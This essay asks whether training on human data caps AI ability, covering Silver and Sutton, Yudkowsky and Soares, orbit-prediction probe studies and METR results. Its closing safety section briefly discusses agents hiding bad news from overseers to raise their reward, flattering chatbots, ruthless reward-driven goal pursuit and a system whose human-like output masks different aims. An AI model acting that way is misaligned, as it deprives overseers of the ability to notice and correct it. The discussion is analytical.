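Some researchers think human data sets a limit that machines can pass only by learning from experience. Others see no limit in principle, because predicting what people write can take more knowledge than the writers had. Both sides can cite the systems that proved open theorems in 2026, which learned from human writing first and very probably practised against a checker afterwards. Many people who work with language models take the intermediate view that human data gives a system its start, and how far it goes after that depends on the feedback it gets.

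### The argument for a ceiling

The best-known case for a ceiling comes from Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver led the AlphaGo team, and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Good human data is finite, and the strongest models have used, or soon will use, most of what could still improve them.
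2. Future theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries are not in the data, because nobody has made them yet.
3. Any fixed method of generating extra data stops helping once the model has become strong enough.
4. So a system that is to go well beyond people needs data that improves as the system does, and it can get this from the results of its own actions.

AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, used human data as a starting point. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

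Silver and Sutton also imagine training an AI on the reasoning of earlier periods. With data from 5,000 years ago, it might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and with data from 300 years ago, in terms of Newton's mechanics. People replaced old ways of thinking by running experiments, and an AI that could not do the same would be stuck with the beliefs in its training data.

Data can contain everything needed to make a discovery without containing the discovery itself. In the experiment with invented facts, a model answered some questions that no single contributor could have answered, by combining what two of them knew. Combining existing knowledge works less well for the physical world. Nobody could have worked out the mass of the electron from the books of 1800, because nobody had made the necessary measurements.

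Silver and Sutton argue that human judgement also limits what a machine can learn. If an expert rates cake recipes by reading them, the system is rewarded only for recipes that look good to the expert, so it never learns that an odd-looking one tastes better. They recommend a "grounded" reward, which measures what happened, such as whether people enjoyed the cake. The same problem arises in Go. When AlphaGo played move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, some professional commentators thought it was a mistake. A system trained on their ratings would have learned to avoid such moves.

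Training on ratings of its answers can make a system more skilled than the people who contributed its data, until the judge can no longer tell which of two answers is better.

### Can current models discover anything?

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton went further than the joint paper, arguing that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. A chess player finds out whether a move won the game, but Sutton said a model that predicts text has no goal in the world, so nothing makes one answer more correct than another. Without a standard of truth, he argued, the model can't have knowledge to build on.

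The psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik had already made a similar distinction in 2023. They compared language models to writing and libraries, which pass on what people already know, and contrasted this imitation with children's ability to innovate. One problem they gave to children, adults and models was to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot with a round base. Children and adults were better than the models at choosing useful but unusual objects like the teapot. Those models are now more than three years old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Sutton has also used a child as an example. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), his talk in Singapore included a video of a baby exploring its toys to illustrate generating new knowledge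 from experience.

Sutton repeated the claim at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July 2026. He said that today's models mainly pass on human knowledge and cannot discover knowledge independently, according to the Chinese news article *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (金, 2026).

The claim did not hold up for long. Taylor (2026) notes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that by August an OpenAI system had produced new mathematical results with proofs that others could check. In October a Claude model found the algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, without human input during the search. If "discover knowledge" includes mathematics, current models can do it.

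Sutton had already offered a defence in the 2025 interview. When Patel brought up models that solve olympiad problems, Sutton answered that mathematics is different, because a model can have the goal of finding a proof, and working out the consequences of assumptions is closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves. On this view, the 2026 proofs show what systems can do when they have a goal and a way to check whether they've reached it, as Sutton has always recommended.

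This defence saves the argument for learning from experience, but it weakens the argument against language models. According to 金, Sutton cited AlphaProof in his talk as evidence that learning from experience works. AlphaProof began with human proofs and then trained against a checker. If AlphaProof counts as a success for learning from experience, so should a language model that begins with human text and then trains against a checker.

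### Predicting more than the writer knew

One argument that human data doesn't limit machine skill is that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. To produce the line "8633, 89, 97", the writer only had to choose 89 and 97 and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right gets 8633 first and has to factorise it to predict the rest, which is much harder than multiplication when the numbers are large.

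Much ordinary writing has the same structure. The results section of a scientific paper records what an experiment found, which the scientists may not have been able to predict. A news story reports events that nobody foresaw. The writers already knew what had happened when they wrote, but the model has to predict it before seeing it.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, use astronomy to argue that an AI could learn things from human records that the people who made them did not understand. In the late 1500s Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets without discovering the laws behind them. Johannes Kepler later used the records to show that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by gravity. Suppose an AI has read only texts from before 1602 and must predict each position of Mars that Brahe wrote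 down. It scores better if it can work out when Mars will appear to move backwards across the sky. Training would therefore strengthen whatever parts of the network helped it predict this motion, even though Brahe never understood the motion himself.

This is consistent with the proof that a perfect imitator only matches the average of its contributors, because the proof assumes that the model and the contributors choose their actions from the same information. Brahe wrote his notes while observing Mars, which the model can't see. A model that predicts those notes perfectly is better than Brahe was at forecasting where Mars will be next month.

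The proof does apply to mistakes, so a model that perfectly predicts a weak chess player will reproduce that player's blunders when it generates moves. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays a person so well that she makes their errors on cue. She may be less error-prone than her character, but her audience still sees the errors. Similarly, something else, such as low temperature or a reward, has to bring out any extra skill the model has. Karvonen's chess network behaved this way, winning far more of its games from chaotic positions once its internal estimate of the players' strength was raised.

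Yudkowsky also calls it a mathematical truth that the models' training task is harder than being a human. Commenters on the essay objected that the two can't be compared on a common scale, since people also face tasks they could always do better. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that better predictions still raise a model's score after it reaches human level. That claim is correct, but it doesn't establish how far any real network will get.

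### What networks learned from orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran something close to the Brahe example. They simulated the planets of 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. The network became extremely accurate, with an average squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that a planet stays where it was.

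They then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law, in which the force between a planet and its sun is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The team trained the network further on examples of the correct force and had it predict the force in other cases. If it already relied on something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. Instead, its predictions were poor. Software that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five formulas left out distance altogether. When the team gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times.

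Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models, including OpenAI's o3, the path of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without telling them that the values were forces. The models mostly failed to fill in the missing values. Newton's law had surely appeared many times in their training text, so they failed because they didn't recognise where it applied. The test was small, and the models are now well out of date.

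Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the design of the network mattered. The 2025 network had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so it had to learn that neighbouring positions are close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead. They also added small errors to the past positions during training so that the network learned to handle its own inaccuracies, much as ALVINN learned from shifted pictures of the road.

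Their last change was to limit how many past positions the network could see. Newton's law needs only two, because over a short time $\Delta t$ a planet moves according to

$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

where $x_t$ is its position at step $t$ and $a$ is the acceleration that gravity causes. The two positions show how fast the planet is moving and in which direction, so the network only has to work out $a$. Liu and colleagues then used linear probes to look for the force, and for the size and shape of the orbit, inside the network. A score of 1 means that the probe reads the quantity perfectly.

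| Past positions the network could see | Probe for Newton's force | Probe for Kepler's ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

With a long record, the network used Kepler's solution, fitting an ellipse and continuing the curve. Training rewards prediction, and this method predicted better because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to small errors than a force calculated from two. The network represented Newton's force precisely only after researchers who knew the answer removed the information that made the ellipse useful. They had also made the problem easier by giving every simulated sun the same mass.

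These studies are often used against Yudkowsky and Soares, who concede in a note that models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. But the example was meant to show that a machine can go beyond the person who kept the records. A network that works out the ellipse from positions alone has done that, since Brahe didn't know about ellipses. The network had far more data than Brahe's journal contained, though, and the data were simulated.

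The harder problem is that ordinary training may reward such insight too little. Suppose that planetary positions make up one token in 10 million, and that understanding orbits narrows each from 20 equally likely values to one. The score on each of those tokens rises by $\ln 20 \approx 3$, but the average over all the text rises by only 0.0000003, so a network with limited capacity can gain more by learning almost any common pattern.

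Learning a general law may still help a model that has to predict many different things. Newton's law of gravity also covers tides, cannonballs and the Moon, so a model that has to predict all of them would gain more from learning it than a model trained only on planets. The orbit studies did not test this, but they do show that near-perfect prediction doesn't prove that a model has found the deeper explanation.

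### Human data as a starting point

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, written after he interviewed Sutton, Patel accepts that most future learning may come from experience but denies that this makes using human data a mistake. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, and imitating human data first makes them likely enough to occur, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

A calculation shows why this matters so much. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, finding out whether it succeeded gives on average

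$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is one bit when half the attempts succeed, but only about 0.011 bits when one in 1,000 does. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model would have to write 10 million tokens to get 11 bits. Human text gives the model something to learn from at every token, so it is a much faster way to reach the point where practice begins to work.

Patel compares human data to fossil fuels, an analogy he borrows from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. Both are limited, but people could not have gone from water wheels to solar panels without fossil fuels.

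In the interview, Sutton agreed that starting with human knowledge need not do harm but said that in practice it has always turned out badly, perhaps because researchers get attached to it and neglect methods that can grow with computing power. Sutton's very influential 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* describes this pattern. AlphaGo and its successors partly fit it, since the strongest version used no human games. But AlphaGo had already beaten the best human players after starting from human games, so the human data had not held it below their level. A Go program can also start with random moves and learn from millions of games because the rules always produce a winner, whereas no one has built a system that learned to prove difficult theorems by starting with random symbols.

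Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, takes the opposite approach. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that the company aims to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his co-founder call machine-generated training data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complicated than any simulator. Though Sutton criticizes language models, he says in the podcast that they represent about a quarter of intelligence.

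Patel concedes to Sutton that language models don't keep learning while people use them, that they need enormous amounts of data, and that they practise on tasks people design. If language models lead to human-level AI, Patel expects the systems those models then build to be more like the kind Sutton advocates.

### When the feedback is poor

If human data is a starting point, the next limit is the supply of good feedback. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is not clearly defined, so models are probably weaker at open-ended tasks than at tasks whose results can be checked.

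Recent tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fit this expectation. METR rates tasks by how long they take people, and the length of task that leading models could complete in its original collection had doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR has now added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two tasks, and models may well improve at both. Still, these models were trained on the same web text as others, and they do far better on work that a computer can mark.

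Silver and Sutton argue that a system could learn from many signals in the world, such as exam results, sales, energy use and heart rate. If a user asked for help getting fitter, a network would turn this goal into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The system would then adjust the reward over time according to how satisfied the user was, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a lot of practice.

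Such signals have their own problems. A tutor rewarded for exam results may teach tricks for passing the exam, just as the self-taught cars in Tartu learned to drive around the end of a stop line. Many results also arrive slowly. A proof checker may return a result in seconds, but a drug trial takes years, as Silver and Sutton acknowledge, and a system can't run millions of them. Institutions can be slow too. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider advanced AI a transformative technology, but expect the pace of change in society to depend more on people and organisations than on improvements in the models.

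### Where the two sides talk past each other

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "only". Silver and Sutton say that imitation "in isolation" probably can't produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. Yudkowsky and Soares ask how an AI trained *only* on human data could surpass humans, yet one of their main examples is AlphaGo, which also practised against itself. Sutton's 2026 talk used AlphaGo as evidence for learning from experience, although AlphaGo's training began with human games. Because AlphaGo learned from both, it can't show what human data would do alone. Hardly any current language model can show this either, since developers almost always add reinforcement learning after pretraining.

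The two sides also mean different people when they talk about surpassing humans. A chess model that learned from players rated below 1000 plays at about 1450, which refutes the claim that imitation can never do better than the people it copies. But this result is not evidence against Silver and Sutton's claim, which concerns abilities beyond those of any human.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a machine could surpass people by using human methods faster and with fewer mistakes, as Deep Blue did when it considered possible continuations of a game. They acknowledge that someone might describe recent AI mathematics this way, and reply that this is one way for students to exceed their teachers. Sutton instead asks for the discovery of knowledge that people did not supply. The 2026 proofs include both kinds of success. One model applied a known trick to two distant problems, while the proof of the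 Unique Games Conjecture used a code that was new to specialists. Neither is a discovery about the physical world, where Sutton's argument is now strongest.

The phrase "next-token predictor" causes similar confusion. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the phrase describes what training rewards, not how the trained system works. Human brains also learn partly by predicting what they will sense next, but few people would call this a full description of human thought.

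### Does learning from people make AI safer?

Some writers think the source of a system's skill affects how dangerous it is. A model that learned to predict people will tend to do what a person might do. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, whether or not a person would do it. So the more of its ability a system gets from reinforcement learning, the less we can infer from its human training data about how it will behave. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues along these lines in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He expects powerful systems built mainly on reinforcement learning to pursue their goals much more ruthlessly than language models do.

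Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems which move away from human data and human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret, and that agents which act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to step in. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a mild example of the first problem, since its reasoning became hard to read when the reward depended mostly on correct answers.

Developers can limit the drift by penalising a model for moving too far from human behaviour, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. But this also limits what the model can achieve. Suppose that people, or a model that imitates them, would produce some answer with probability $p$, and that training makes the new model produce it every time. On a common measure of the distance between two policies, the new model has moved by

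$$\log \frac{1}{p}.$$

The distance is 0.9 for an answer that people give 40% of the time, and 27.6 for a proof they would give one time in a trillion. A penalty that kept the model within a distance of 5 would stop it from reliably producing the proof. Such a penalty therefore makes the results that go furthest beyond human writing the hardest to reach.

How far a machine departs from human examples does not measure how dangerous it is. A bizarre proof harms nobody, but a faithful imitator of human writing would lie and make threats, because both are common in it. Yudkowsky raises the deeper objection that a system can predict people without thinking as they do, just as an actress can play a kind character while having quite different aims of her own. If he is right, human-like output is weak evidence of human-like motives even before any reinforcement learning.

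Silver and Sutton also expect learning from experience to bring some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour upsets people and change that behaviour. People could correct a badly chosen reward as the agent learns, so an agent told to make paperclips would get a different goal long before it used up the Earth's resources. Experiments in the physical world also take time, which would slow down any AI that was improving itself.

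The corrections work only if people see the problem and the agent lets them fix it. An agent rewarded for satisfying users can raise its reward by hiding bad news, much as chatbots learn to flatter. Experiments do slow agents down in medicine and materials science, but that delay gives little protection in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a result almost at once and reinforcement learning has already worked best.
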